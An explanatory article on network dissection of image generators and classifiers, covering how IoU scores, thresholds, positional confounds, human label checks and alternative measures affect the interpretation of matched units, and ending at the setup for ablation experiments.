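The code's settings don't always match one of the published versions. If the user doesn't choose a threshold, the main function combines the 0.5% threshold from 2017 with the 0.05 cut-off from 2019, and also requires an information quality ratio above 0.01. For generators, the code saves time by labelling images at half their width and height, so a 256×256 image has 128×128 masks. Anyone reporting the number of matched units should therefore state the settings as well as the method.

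The official copy of the 2019 code was last changed in May 2021, according to an April 2025 record on Ecosyste.ms, so it may need adapting to run with current software. The 2019 study's project page links to two tutorials that run in a web browser, and states that the 2020 paper updates the methods. The newer code is in a separate repository, *What is the Role of a Neuron?* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), and can dissect both classifiers and generators. According to its project page, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), it includes the analysis needed to reproduce the paper's results, with scripts that install the required software and download the trained networks and datasets.

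## What an overlap score does and does not tell you

An IoU of about 0.05 with trees can come from a unit that is active only on trees, or from one whose activity is unrelated to trees. To tell these cases apart, you need two more numbers: the highest score the unit could have reached, and the score an unrelated unit would get. You can calculate both from the definition of IoU with simple arithmetic, though the main texts of the three dissection papers don't report them.

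### The highest possible score and the chance score

Suppose a unit is active on a share q of all pixels in the sample, and a concept covers a share p. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller of the two masks, and the union can't be smaller than the larger one. This sets an upper limit:

highest possible IoU = min(p, q) ÷ max(p, q)

If the unit is unrelated to the concept, a share p of its active pixels will still belong to the concept by luck. The overlap is then pq, and the union is the sum of the two shares minus the overlap:

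chance IoU = pq ÷ (p + q − pq)

Scores in a finite sample scatter around this value, so some unrelated units will do slightly better. The table applies both formulas to a few cases and adds the pixel accuracy of an unrelated unit:

| Concept's share (p) | Unit's share (q) | Highest IoU | Chance IoU | Chance pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1 | 0.005 | 0.98 |
| 20% | 1% | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
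| 10% | 10% | 1 | 0.053 | 0.82 |
| 20% | 20% | 1 | 0.11 | 0.68 |

With the 2020 threshold and a concept that covers a fifth of the pixels, a unit unrelated to the concept scores 0.01 and a perfect one scores 0.05. A score of 0.045 is therefore close to the best possible, even though it looks negligible.

When a unit's mask and a concept's mask each cover a tenth of the pixels, a unit unrelated to the concept passes both of the 2019 cut-offs, which require an IoU above 0.05 and a pixel accuracy above 0.75. When each covers a fifth, the unit's IoU is higher but its accuracy is too low. For masks of equal size, an unrelated unit passes both cut-offs when each mask covers between about 9.5% and 14.6% of the pixels, a plausible share for a large piece of furniture in pictures of rooms. The 2019 rule selects the most informative threshold, but no threshold is informative for an unrelated unit,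 so the size of its mask depends on noise. Some of these masks could fall in the range that passes both cut-offs.

The fixed thresholds of 2017 and 2020 don't have this problem. An unrelated unit's IoU can't exceed q, which is 0.005 in the 2017 version and 0.01 in the 2020 version. The cut-off of 0.04 is therefore at least eight times the chance score in the 2017 version and at least four times in the 2020 version.

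How much a unit has to do to reach 0.04 still depends on the concept. With the 2020 threshold, the requirements are:

| Concept's share of pixels | Share of active pixels that must be on the concept | The same share by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 1% |
| 5% | 23% | 5% |
| 20% | 81% | 20% |

A unit can be labelled "lamp" even if more than nine tenths of its active area lies outside lamps, whereas a unit labelled "wall" must have most of its active area on walls.

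Zhou and colleagues describe the IoU as an objective confidence score that is comparable across networks. This is reasonable for the classifiers in the 2017 study because they all received the same Broden images, so each concept covered the same share of pixels for every network. Generators make their own images, so a concept's share of pixels can differ between them. If tables cover 15% of one generator's pixels and 5% of another's, a unit that is active on 10% of the pixels and unrelated to tables will score 0.06 in the first and 0.03 in the second.

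### What particular scores mean

Bau and colleagues show two generator units as examples of close matches, one with an IoU of 0.34 with tables and the other with an IoU of 0.29 with sofas. These scores are lower than the share of each mask that lies inside the other, because the IoU counts every misplaced pixel in the union. If the two masks are the same size, that share is 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU), which is 51% for the table unit and 45% for the sofa unit.

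Both scores are well above chance. An unrelated unit can't score more than the concept's share of the pixels, so tables would have to fill at least 34% of all the dining-room images for chance alone to explain the table unit's score. Both scores are also high for masks made from an 8×8 grid. The segmentation network's mean IoU of 23.4% for objects is only roughly comparable, because it measures the network's agreement with human outlines, whereas the units' scores measure agreement with the network.

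A useful unit can also have a much lower score. In the 2020 scene classifier, unit 150, the airplane unit, has an IoU of 0.09. Airplanes are rare in the scene photographs, since only five of the 365 scene categories involve aviation. If airplanes covered 0.2% of the pixels, a unit active on 1% of the pixels could score at most 0.2. With a score of 0.09, it would cover about half of the airplane pixels, and 10% of its active pixels would be on airplanes, compared with 0.2% by chance.

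Bau and colleagues tested the same unit on ImageNet, a collection of object photographs not used to train the network. They labelled an image "airplane" if the unit's highest activation in it exceeded 23.4. These labels were right 85.6% of the time, with airplane and non-airplane images weighted equally. Unlike the IoU, this test ignores where in the image the unit is active, but it shows that a unit with an IoU of 0.09 can separate airplanes from most other things.

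They ran a similar test on unit 314 of the kitchen generator, which matches parts of windows. They took 800 generated images in which windows covered more than 5% of the area and 800 in which they didn't. A threshold on the unit's highest activation separated the two groups with 78.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. But the generator also drew large windows in some images without activating the unit, which suggests that other units can produce them. The pooled score counts those windows as misses, but it can't distinguish misses from a few images where the unit is inactive from misses caused by slightly misplaced edges in every image.

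### Position as a confounder

The chance formula assumes that an unrelated unit's active pixels are equally likely to fall anywhere in the image. But in photographs of rooms, ceilings are at the top, floors are at the bottom, and beds are usually in the lower half. A unit that is always active at the top of the image will overlap with ceilings even though its active area doesn't depend on where the ceiling is in each image.

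Suppose that ceilings fill the top 10% of the image in a third of the sample, the top 20% in another third, and the top 30% in the rest. A unit that is active on the top 20% of every image gets an IoU of 0.71, more than twice the score of the table unit, and agrees with the ceiling mask on 93% of pixels. Choosing the threshold by mutual information doesn't rule out this unit either, because pixels inside its mask are more likely to show a ceiling than pixels outside it.

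In the first layer of the living-room generator, Bau and colleagues found almost no units that matched objects, apart from two that were "biased towards the ceiling of the room". This layer has only 4×4 cells and is one step from the random numbers. A unit there could be labelled "ceiling" because it favours the top row in every image, even if it encodes nothing about ceilings. We can't tell from the published score whether these two units do more than favour the top row.

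A simple control would help. Instead of comparing a unit's map for an image with the concept mask for the same image, one compares it with the mask for a different image, chosen at random. This keeps the size of both masks and their usual positions, but removes any connection between what the unit does in one image and what that image contains. For the ceiling example, with a large sample, the results would be:

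| Unit | IoU with the same image's mask | IoU with another image's mask |
|---|---|---|
| Always active on the top 20% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Active on exactly each image's ceiling | 1 | 0.64 |
| Active on a random 20% of pixels | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The difference between the two columns is the part of the score that depends on the individual image. It is zero for the unit that is always active at the top of the image. The perfect ceiling unit still scores 0.64 after the swap, because ceilings are in much the same place in every image. The second score would be much lower for a unit that is active where there are lamps, because lamps are small and their position varies between images.

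The control only requires a second pass over masks the program has already computed, so it needs no new images. The 2017 and 2019 papers don't report it, and neither does the main text of the 2020 paper.

The 2019 paper instead provides varied examples. The tables that the dining-room unit matches differ in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and clutter, and Bau and colleagues write that the only obvious thing they have in common is being tables. This variety is good evidence that the unit doesn't follow a fixed pattern of pixels, but weaker evidence that it doesn't respond to position, because dining tables tend to be in the lower middle of a photograph whatever they look like.

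### Freiesleben's objections

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that the evidence for concepts in single units is weak. On his definition, part of a network represents a concept only if it is active on instances of the concept and if removing or changing it alters how the network handles the concept. He accepts that matches between units and concepts are not random, but thinks the details of the 2017 classifier study are unimpressive:

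- The best example units have an IoU of about 30%.
- The cut-off of 0.04 is very low, and the paper doesn't explain it.
- Even in ResNet, the network with the most matches, only a small fraction of units pass the cut-off, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit.
- Many concepts match several units, up to 37 in the case of "airplane".
- A match says nothing about whether the network uses the unit.

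Freiesleben's complaint about the low scores is partly about the threshold. In the 2017 version, every unit is active on 0.5% of the positions, so an IoU of 0.30 is only possible for concepts that cover between about 0.15% and 1.7% of the pixels, and at either end of that range it is the highest possible score. Freiesleben reads it as a 30% match between the unit and the concept, which is too harsh.

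Freiesleben is right that the cut-off has no stated justification. He is asking whether a unit with a score of 0.05 represents anything. Bau and colleagues had reported that the ranking of networks was stable at other cut-offs, which doesn't answer him because a ranking only compares networks with each other. The ranking of ten networks could stay the same at every cut-off even if most of the matches in each were poor. They also report the stable ranking in a single sentence, without the counts.

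The small number of matched units is harder to interpret, because some unmatched units may correspond to nothing a person could name, while others may correspond to concepts missing from the vocabulary. Having several units for one concept does not clearly count against representation either, since different units could correspond to different kinds of airplane, for example.

Freiesleben directs his criticism about function at classifiers. He calls the 2019 work on generators "a strong step in the right direction" because it involves switching units off and on to see how the image changes.

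### Comparing the labels with people's descriptions

Bau and colleagues checked their labels against human judgement for one layer of one generator. For each of the 512 units in layer4 of the living-room generator, they showed paid online workers the images that activated the unit most, with the active patches highlighted. Five to nine workers described each unit in one or two words, giving 3,728 labels.

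For 201 of the units, at least half of the labels were the same word, such as "sofa", "fireplace" or "wicker". Bau and colleagues treated these units as interpretable to people and compared the words with the automatic labels:

| Group of units | Number |
|---|---|
| All units in the layer | 512 |
| Units with a consensus word | 201 |
| Of these, units with an automatic label (IoU above 0.05) | 154 |
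| Of these, units where the automatic label was the same word | 104 |

Most of the 50 differences between the program's labels and the human labels were small. The program gave "ottoman" where people wrote "sofa", "painting" for "picture", and "curtain" for "window". Bau and colleagues call these slight shifts in specificity, but a curtain isn't a kind of window. Curtains and windows often appear in the same place, so a coarse mask can overlap with both.

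A second group of workers then judged whether the labels were accurate. For 149 of the 154 units, most raters accepted the automatic label. They also accepted the human label for all 201 units, which isn't surprising, since Bau and colleagues had selected these units because people agreed about them.

In one of the five rejected cases, the workers called the unit "sofa" and the program called it "ceiling". In all five, the workers judged by the 20 images that activated the unit most, while the program counted pixels in 1,000 images, so neither label is simply wrong. Because the 2019 threshold depends on the concept, the mask for ceilings may also include much weaker activity than the patches the workers saw.

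This difference affects the 149 successes too. In *CoSy*, a paper on evaluating descriptions of units, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) point out that the most activating images show only the extreme end of a unit's range and may not represent its overall behaviour. When raters accept "sofa" for the top 20 of 1,000 images, or 2%, they confirm that the unit's strongest activity is on sofas, but not that its weaker activity is also on sofas or that every sofa activates it.

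The other 47 units with a consensus word had no confident automatic label. Some of them correspond to things that the segmentation network has no class for. The clearest example is unit 11, which is consistently active on white letterbox bars, the stripes that fill the space at the top and bottom of the image when a picture is wider than its frame. The generator reproduces these bars as part of the image, and people recognised them easily. The unit still counts as unmatched, although it appears to track its subject more reliably than many labelled units do.

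If the 47 units count as failures, the method found an acceptable label for 149 of the 201 units, or 74%. The 2017 study included a similar check on AlexNet, an early classifier, with 15 images per unit. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for interpretable units and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones, because Broden's colours and textures were too limited to describe what those units respond to.

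The generator check leaves out most of the layer. For 311 of the 512 units, no word made up at least half of the raters' labels. Bau and colleagues don't report how many of these units the program labelled, or whether raters would have accepted the program's labels. Yet the published counts of matched units include any unit that passes the cut-offs, whether or not people agree on what it shows. The accuracy of 149 out of 154 therefore applies to the units that were easiest to describe.

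### Descriptions without a fixed vocabulary

The letterbox unit shows a limitation of using a fixed list of concepts. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) replace the list with free text in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. Their method, MILAN, generates a short phrase for each unit, such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects".

MILAN starts from the 15 images that activate a unit most, with a mask that marks the top 1% of the unit's activity. A captioning network proposes up to 50 descriptions of what the marked regions have in common. MILAN then picks the description d with the highest value of:

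log p(d | E) − 0.2 × log p(d)

Here E is the set of marked regions, p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would describe those regions with d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any unit at all. Subtracting the second term penalises phrases that fit almost everything, such as "objects".

To train the networks that estimate these probabilities, Hernandez and colleagues collected about 60,000 human descriptions of 20,000 units in seven networks. About 8,700 of the units come from two versions of the GAN BigGAN, one trained on ImageNet and the other on scene photographs. BigGAN normally receives a class label along with its random numbers, so its units are not evidence of what a generator learns without labels, but they can be used to test the descriptions.

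Hernandez and colleagues scored MILAN's descriptions of units with BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning and gives identical texts a score of 1. When the training data included 90% of a network's units, the descriptions of the remaining units scored 0.49 and 0.52 for the two BigGANs, compared with 0.28 to 0.47 for the classifiers. When they trained MILAN only on classifiers, its score on BigGAN units fell to 0.34. MILAN also gave some vague descriptions, such as "similar color patterns" for a BigGAN unit that people described as "sea life".

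The MILAN paper compares its method with network dissection, but only on four classifiers. MILAN's BERTScores were between 0.31 and 0.38, and dissection's were between 0.21 and 0.25. BERTScore favours phrases that resemble human descriptions, so a method that can only output a single word is at a disadvantage. There is no equivalent comparison for generators.

Free text only partly solves the vocabulary problem. MILAN could in principle describe letterbox bars, but it tends to become vague when a concept was missing from its training data. If a unit is inactive on many sofas, its IoU with "sofa" falls, but its MILAN description doesn't reflect this because MILAN uses only regions where the unit is active. Hernandez and colleagues call the descriptions partial and potentially noisy.

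### Whether IoU is a good measure

Even with perfect masks, one could measure the agreement between a unit and a concept in many ways. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 measures that researchers have used or could use for this purpose. They begin with a unit that is active on pets, and six images that show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the first three:

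| Label for the unit | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall here is the share of active images that fit the label, and precision is the share of images fitting the label on which the unit is active. For a unit that responds to pets, the label "pet" has the same recall as "animal", which is too broad, and the same precision as "dog" or "cat", which are too narrow. Of the three measures, only IoU is higher for "pet" than for the other labels.

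Two tests turn this example into a general procedure. The missing-labels test deletes each positive label of a unit's correct concept with a probability of one half, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra-labels test adds positive labels to randomly chosen inputs until the concept has about twice as many, which makes it too broad. The score should fall in both tests. For a perfect match, the IoU falls from 1 to about 0.5.

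Oikarinen and colleagues applied the tests to units in image and language networks, and to simulated units that match a concept perfectly. A measure passes if its score falls noticeably for more than 90% of units in every version of the tests. They then ranked the measures on units whose correct concept is known, such as those in the final layer of a classifier, where each unit stands for one class. A good measure should give the correct pairs of unit and concept higher scores than the incorrect ones. The last column shows how well each measure did this, with 1 as a perfect result:

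| Measure | Score falls with missing labels | Score falls with extra labels | Ranking of correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% of units | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | 0.67 |

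The top four measures in the table passed, as did the F1-score, which always ranks pairs in the same order as IoU. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision and recall over all possible thresholds. AUC is the probability that an input on which the unit is active ranks above one on which it isn't.

Most of the failures occur because concepts are usually rare. If a concept applies to one input in 1,000, doubling its labels adds a label to only one more input in 1,000. Accuracy and AUC hardly change, because they give so much weight to inputs where both the unit and the concept are absent. IoU ignores those inputs, so it falls by half. This supports the 2019 decision to use pixel accuracy only as a second condition alongside IoU.

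Some of the 149 labels that people accepted in the human check of the living-room generator could be too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues show that asking people whether a label fits a unit's most activating images amounts to measuring recall alone, and recall failed the extra-labels test for every unit. Raters who accept "sofa" for a set of highlighted sofas would probably accept "furniture" as well. IoU is a better safeguard against labels that are too broad.

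Correlation probably ranked higher than IoU because it uses the unit's actual values, while IoU first uses a threshold to reduce them to a yes or no. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that thresholding discards useful information and that no single threshold suits every unit. They are more cautious about cosine similarity because its value depends heavily on a unit's average activation.

A reliable measure must pass both tests, but Oikarinen and colleagues don't claim that passing them is enough. They also didn't test any generators. For a generator, correlation would remove the two problems of scale, because it needs no activation threshold and its value for an unrelated unit is zero however common the concept is. But it wouldn't remove the problem of position. In the ceiling example, the mask covering the top fifth of every image has a correlation of 0.79 with the ceilings.

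## Which concepts the channels of generators match

Some comparisons of generators count matched units, while others count distinct concepts. A change in training can affect the two counts quite differently.

### Several units for the same object

The table unit with an IoU of 0.34 is unit 65 in layer3 of a dining-room generator, and the sofa unit with an IoU of 0.29 is unit 37 in layer4 of a living-room generator. Bau and colleagues found that 31 of the 512 units (6%) in the dining-room layer match tables or parts of tables, and 65 of the 512 units (13%) in the living-room layer match sofas.

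Some of these units may specialise in one kind of sofa or one end of a table, while others may be near-duplicates. The totals don't distinguish these cases. They may also include some weak matches, because a unit unrelated to a large piece of furniture can sometimes pass the 2019 cut-offs. On the 2019 project page, Bau and colleagues give unit 365 for trees, unit 43 for domes, unit 14 for grass and unit 276 for towers as examples from layer4 of a church generator. The experiments on removing trees or adding doors use sets of 20 units.

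Unit 314, the kitchen generator's window unit, shows how this redundancy affects a single unit. Bau and colleagues applied a threshold of 8.03 to its highest activation in each image. This identified images that had large windows with 78.2% accuracy, or about 349 errors in 1,600 images.

The paper doesn't report how many errors there were of each of the two possible kinds. In the first kind, unit 314 stays below the threshold although windows cover more than 5% of the image. If all 349 errors were like this, the generator would have drawn 44% of the 800 large-window images without much activity in the unit. In the second, the unit exceeds the threshold although windows cover less than 5%. Some of these errors may be harmless, because a unit that is active on a small window still fits its label.

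High activity in unit 314 is fairly good evidence that the image will contain a large window. Low activity is weaker evidence that it won't, because, according to Bau and colleagues, the generator often draws large windows while the unit is inactive.

### From the first layer to the last

Bau and colleagues dissected all 14 internal layers of the living-room generator. In the first layer, almost no units match objects, though two favour the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 have many units that match objects and parts, and layers 4 to 6 match the widest variety of objects. From layer 10 on, the units mostly match local patterns such as materials, edges and colours.

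The number of units can't explain the increase, because layers 1 to 6 all have 512 of them. The finer grid may explain part of it, since a layer 4 map has four times as many cells as a layer 1 map. The later decline is partly due to the smaller number of units. Layer 7 has 256 units and layer 13 has 32, so layer 13 could match at most 32 concepts, one per unit. But this doesn't explain why the remaining matches are with materials, since a smaller layer could still have units for sofas and tables.

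The 2019 vocabulary included materials but not edges or colours, so the claim that late layers follow edges and colours seems to come from looking at the images, not from IoU scores.

Object units appear at somewhat different depths in different generators. The dining-room generator has its 31 table units in layer3, while in the kitchen generator, which Bau and colleagues dissected in 2020, layer5 matches the most distinct objects and parts. The middle layers have the most object matches in both generators with published results for every layer, but two generators of the same design are a small sample.

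### Comparison with a scene classifier

In the same paper, Bau and colleagues dissected VGG-16, a classifier with 13 convolutional layers, trained on 1.8 million photographs with 365 scene labels. They used the same segmentation network, concepts and thresholds as for the kitchen generator. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 is called conv5_3, and conv5_1 is two layers earlier:

| Network and layer | Objects | Parts | Materials | Colours |
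|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, conv5_1 | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| VGG-16, conv5_3 | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 |
| Kitchen generator, layer5 | 19 | 41 | 1 | 6 |

The rows for VGG-16 count distinct concepts. The paper describes the generator's numbers as counts of units, which would mean that 67 of 512 units matched a concept. But these numbers accompany a chart that lists each matched concept, so they may be counts of concepts too.

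Under either interpretation, VGG-16 matches more kinds of object than the generator does, because each unit has only one label, so the generator's 19 object units can't match more than 19 kinds. This isn't certain for parts, because the generator could match fewer kinds of part than VGG-16 if several of its 41 part units share a label.

The difference in objects is expected, because Bau and colleagues tested VGG-16 on photographs of all 365 scene types, including airfields and ski resorts, while the generator generates only kitchens. A generator that never generates an airplane can't have a unit that matches airplanes. The object counts of 51 and 19 therefore don't show that training with labels produces more object units than training without them.

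The position of the object units is a more useful comparison. In VGG-16, units match the widest variety of objects in the last convolutional layer and the widest variety of parts two layers earlier. In the generator, both peak in the fifth of 15 layers. The two peak layers for objects have the same number of units (512) and the same cell size (16×16 image pixels), so neither explains the difference.

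The likely explanation is that the two networks work in opposite directions. VGG-16 starts with pixels and has to name a scene, so information about objects is most useful just before the final decision. After layer5, the generator still has to turn its representation of an oven into pixels, and it has ten more layers to do this. In both networks, most object units are several layers away from the pixels.

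The generator also matches more parts than objects, while the last layer of VGG-16 matches more objects than parts. Most of the part classes are object halves defined by a program, but both networks were compared with the same list of classes, so the list alone can't explain the difference. The generator may have more part units because it has to put the top and bottom of a chair in the right places, while a classifier may only need to detect that there is a chair. Nobody has tested this explanation.

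### How the matches depend on the scene

Bau and colleagues compared layer4 in generators trained on four scene categories. The kitchen generator has units for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools. The conference-room generator has separate units for people's heads and bodies, and one that the project page describes as a business-suit unit.

The matched units in the kitchen generator cover 6 kinds of object, 34 kinds of part and 2 materials. Those in the church generator cover 7 kinds of object, 13 kinds of part and 2 materials. Of the 13 church parts, people had named only "dome" and "cloud". The other 11 are halves defined by a program, such as the top half of a building, and four of them are halves of the sky. The sky is in roughly the same place in most church pictures, so position alone could explain some of these matches, as with the ceilings.

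The concepts that a generator's channels match necessarily depend partly on the scene type, because the method can only find objects that the generator draws. Knowing which common objects have matching channels is more informative.

The 2017 classifier study avoids this problem because it tested every network on the same Broden photographs. Bau and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise scenes matched more distinct concepts than networks trained on ImageNet, whose photographs mostly centre on one object. They suggest that detecting more objects helps a network recognise a scene, since a scene contains several. The training data can therefore affect which units develop.

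### Changes to the training method

Bau and colleagues also compared three bedroom generators by Karras and colleagues. The first is a basic Progressive GAN. In the second, the discriminator also receives the minibatch standard deviation, a measure of how much the images in a batch differ from one another. If the generated images are too similar, the discriminator can use this to identify them, so the generator has to produce more varied ones.

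The third generator adds pixelwise normalisation. At each position in a layer, it divides every unit's value by the root mean square of all the units' values at that position. This keeps the activations from growing out of control during training. The numbers of matched units in layer4, and the highest IoU of any unit with beds and windows, are:

| Generator | Object units | Part units | Material units | Total | Best bed IoU | Best window IoU |
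|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 74 | 84 | 9 | 167 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| With minibatch statistics | 55 | 128 | 6 | 189 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| With pixel normalisation as well | 82 | 128 | 16 | 226 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

According to Bau and colleagues, minibatch statistics increased the number of distinct object, part and material concepts that units matched by more than 40%. The total number of matched units rose by only 13%, from 167 to 189, and this gain came entirely from parts. The number of object units fell by about a quarter, and the best bed unit became a worse match.

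Pixel normalisation then raised the total from 189 to 226, which Bau and colleagues report as a 19% increase. They tested it only in combination with minibatch statistics, so its effect on the basic generator is unknown. In the 2017 study, however, adding batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values across a batch of images, considerably reduced the number of concepts a classifier matched. The classifier's accuracy still rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%.

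Each row in the comparison of generators covers one trained model, and Bau and colleagues don't report retraining any of them from different random starting weights. They did this three times with one classifier design, and the numbers of matched units and concepts were similar each time. This is mildly reassuring, but GAN training is less stable than classifier training, so a difference of 37 units between two generators could partly be chance.

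Across the three bedroom generators, the number of matched units rose as the images became more realistic. But more realistic images may also be labelled more accurately, which would raise the scores of units that already corresponded to beds. The count could then rise without any change in how the generators represent objects.

The same problem affects the results on training time. Bau and colleagues dissected layer4 of a bedroom generator at several points during training. As training went on, more units matched objects, the matches covered more kinds of object, and the average IoU rose. However, early in training a Progressive GAN produces only small images with little detail, and these images are harder to label. Some of the increase may therefore come from more accurate labelling. The result also comes from a single training run.

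For classifiers, the labels can't cause an increase in object units during training, because the test photographs stay the same throughout. Bau and colleagues found that object and part units began to appear in AlexNet after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, or roughly one pass through its 2.4 million training photographs. They found no sign that units matched textures or materials first and objects later. This makes it more plausible that object units in a generator also develop gradually, but it doesn't show how much of the generator's measured increase is real.

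### Other networks trained without labels

The 2017 study also tested self-supervised networks, which learn without human labels from tasks whose answers a program can take from the data. One network reassembled shuffled pieces of a photograph, another added colour to black-and-white pictures, and a third predicted the sound that accompanied a video frame. The study covered ten such tasks, and all the networks used AlexNet or a design derived from it.

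Bau and colleagues found that the last convolutional layer of self-supervised networks matched many textures but relatively few objects. Training on 365 scene labels gave the largest number of distinct concepts. They also plotted the number of objects each network matched against how well its activations could be used to recognise 40 human actions. The networks trained with labels and the self-supervised networks formed two separate groups. They concluded that self-supervised tasks were much less effective than human labels at producing units that match concepts.

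The units also differed between tasks. The sound network had some units for objects and parts, and Bau and colleagues suggest that recognising people and cars may help it to predict sounds. The colouring network had almost no colour units, since its input was black and white. They propose that a network develops the units its task requires. Textures may be enough to colour a photograph, in which case training is unlikely to produce a unit for chairs.

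The generator results are consistent with this idea. A generator also learns without object labels, but it has to draw every object in the picture. It has object and part units, which shows that training without labels does not inevitably lead to the weak results of 2017.

These results don't show that a generator learns objects better than the self-supervised networks did, because the studies differed in too many other ways. AlexNet has only five convolutional layers, and its last one has 256 units, half as many as each of the generator's middle layers. When Bau and colleagues tripled the width of that layer in a scene classifier, it matched many more concepts, although widening it further added few. The generator studies also included halves of objects as concepts, which the 2017 study did not.

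The missing texture labels are a bigger problem, because without them we can't tell from the published results whether generators also have more texture units than object units. It would be fairer to train a generator and a self-supervised network of similar size on the same photographs and score both against the same concepts.

### When no unit matches a concept

If no unit in a layer matches "person", the layer may encode people across many units, none of which overlaps well with people on its own, or the generator may hardly ever draw people. Dissection gives the same result in both cases, so telling them apart requires a separate check of what the generator draws.

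In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) passed 10,000 generated images and 10,000 training photographs through the segmentation network used for dissection, and measured the area that each of 336 object classes covered in each set. If curtains cover much less area in the generated bedrooms than in the photographs, the generator is drawing too few curtains or drawing them too small.

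They combined the differences into one number, the Fréchet Segmentation Distance (FSD). It has the same form as the FID, but replaces the numbers from the Inception network with the area of each class:

FSD = ‖μ_g − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_t − 2(Σ_g Σ_t)^½)

Here μ_g and μ_t are lists of the average area of each class in the generated images and the training photographs. The tables Σ_g and Σ_t record how those areas vary together, and Tr adds up the entries on a table's diagonal. For bedrooms, the results were:

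| Images compared with bedroom photographs | FSD |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 428.4 |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 |
| StyleGAN, a later design | 22.6 |
| A second sample of bedroom photographs | 5.57 |

The last row shows how much difference to expect from sampling alone. All three generators are well above it, and the individual classes show what they leave out:

| Generator | Objects with too little area |
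|---|---|
| WGAN-GP, bedrooms | Beds, curtains, cushions |
| Progressive GAN, bedrooms | People, cushions, carpets, lamps, several kinds of furniture |
| StyleGAN, bedrooms | Doors, wardrobes, people |
| Progressive GAN, churches | People, cars, fences, palm trees, signboards |
| Progressive GAN, kitchens | Chairs, stove exhausts |
| Progressive GAN, living rooms | Coffee tables, ottomans |

On the project page, Bau and colleagues add that the church generator produces too much earth, river and rock, which are simpler than people or cars. Rarity doesn't fully explain what is missing, because people are more common than fountains in the church photographs, yet the generator omits people rather than fountains. The paper leaves the reason open.

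Area alone can't distinguish a missing person from a badly drawn one, because the segmentation network might label a distorted person as something else. So Bau and colleagues took real photographs containing the neglected objects and looked for the closest image the generator could make. Searching for a latent vector didn't work well for a generator with 15 layers, so they searched for feature maps in a middle layer from which the later layers could reproduce the photograph.

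The search has three steps:

1. An encoder estimates a latent vector for the photograph.
2. The early layers turn this vector into feature maps, with a small adjustment δ after each layer.
3. An optimisation procedure changes the adjustments to minimise the difference between the photograph and the output, plus the sum of ‖δ‖² over the layers.

The second term in step 3 keeps the feature maps close to ones the early layers would normally produce. Given the right feature maps, the later layers can make any image the whole generator can. So if the later layers can't draw a particular person from any feature maps, the whole generator can't either. The reverse isn't true, because the early layers may never produce the feature maps that the search finds.

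In the reconstructions, plausible scenery replaced large human figures, and the parallel lines of a fence disappeared. The project page shows similar results for vehicles, signs and monuments. Bau and colleagues write that the generator treats a neglected object "as if the object was not part of the scene" instead of drawing it badly.

They argue that the search is unlikely to be at fault, because it reproduced generated images with over 99% accuracy. But for those images, an exact solution exists close to where the search begins. For a photograph, the search could miss a better solution, or the penalty on large adjustments could rule it out. The reconstructions are therefore good evidence that the generator doesn't normally draw large human figures, but weaker evidence that its later layers can't draw them.

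If the church generator has no unit for people, that is probably because it generates so few of them. The conference-room generator has units for heads and bodies, so people aren't too complex for this kind of network to represent in single units.

A generator can still have a unit that matches a concept it draws over too little area. The living-room generator draws too few ottomans, but in the check against human descriptions, dissection labelled at least one of its units "ottoman". Either the generator still draws enough ottomans to produce a match, or the segmentation network mistakes parts of sofas for ottomans.

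The first layer of the living-room generator lacks units that match sofas. This isn't because the generator omits sofas, since the finished images contain them and many units in layer4 match them. The first layer's coarse grid may be part of the reason, but the information about sofas is probably also spread over many units.

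## Whether matched channels cause the objects they match

A unit can be active where trees appear without helping to draw them. Suppose units A and B are active on exactly the same tree pixels, and the next layer multiplies A's values by 2 and B's by 0. Both units have the same IoU with trees, because IoU doesn't depend on the weights that come after a unit, but only A can help to draw the trees.

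Testing units one at a time can lead to the opposite mistake. If A and another unit, C, can each make the later layers draw a tree, switching off A alone won't remove the tree, even though A normally helps to draw it. The kitchen generator may well have such substitutes, since it can draw large windows while unit 314 is inactive. Bau and colleagues therefore switch sets of units off and on, and measure how much of the object the generator then draws.

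### Ablation, insertion and the average causal effect

The experiments divide a layer's output into two parts. The first, r_U, contains the values of a chosen set of units, U, at chosen locations in their feature maps. The second, r_rest, contains all the other values in the layer. If f stands for the later layers, they can produce three images from the same latent vector:

original image: x = f(r_U, r_rest)

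image with U ablated: x_a = f(0, r_rest)

image with U inserted: x_i = f(k, r_rest)

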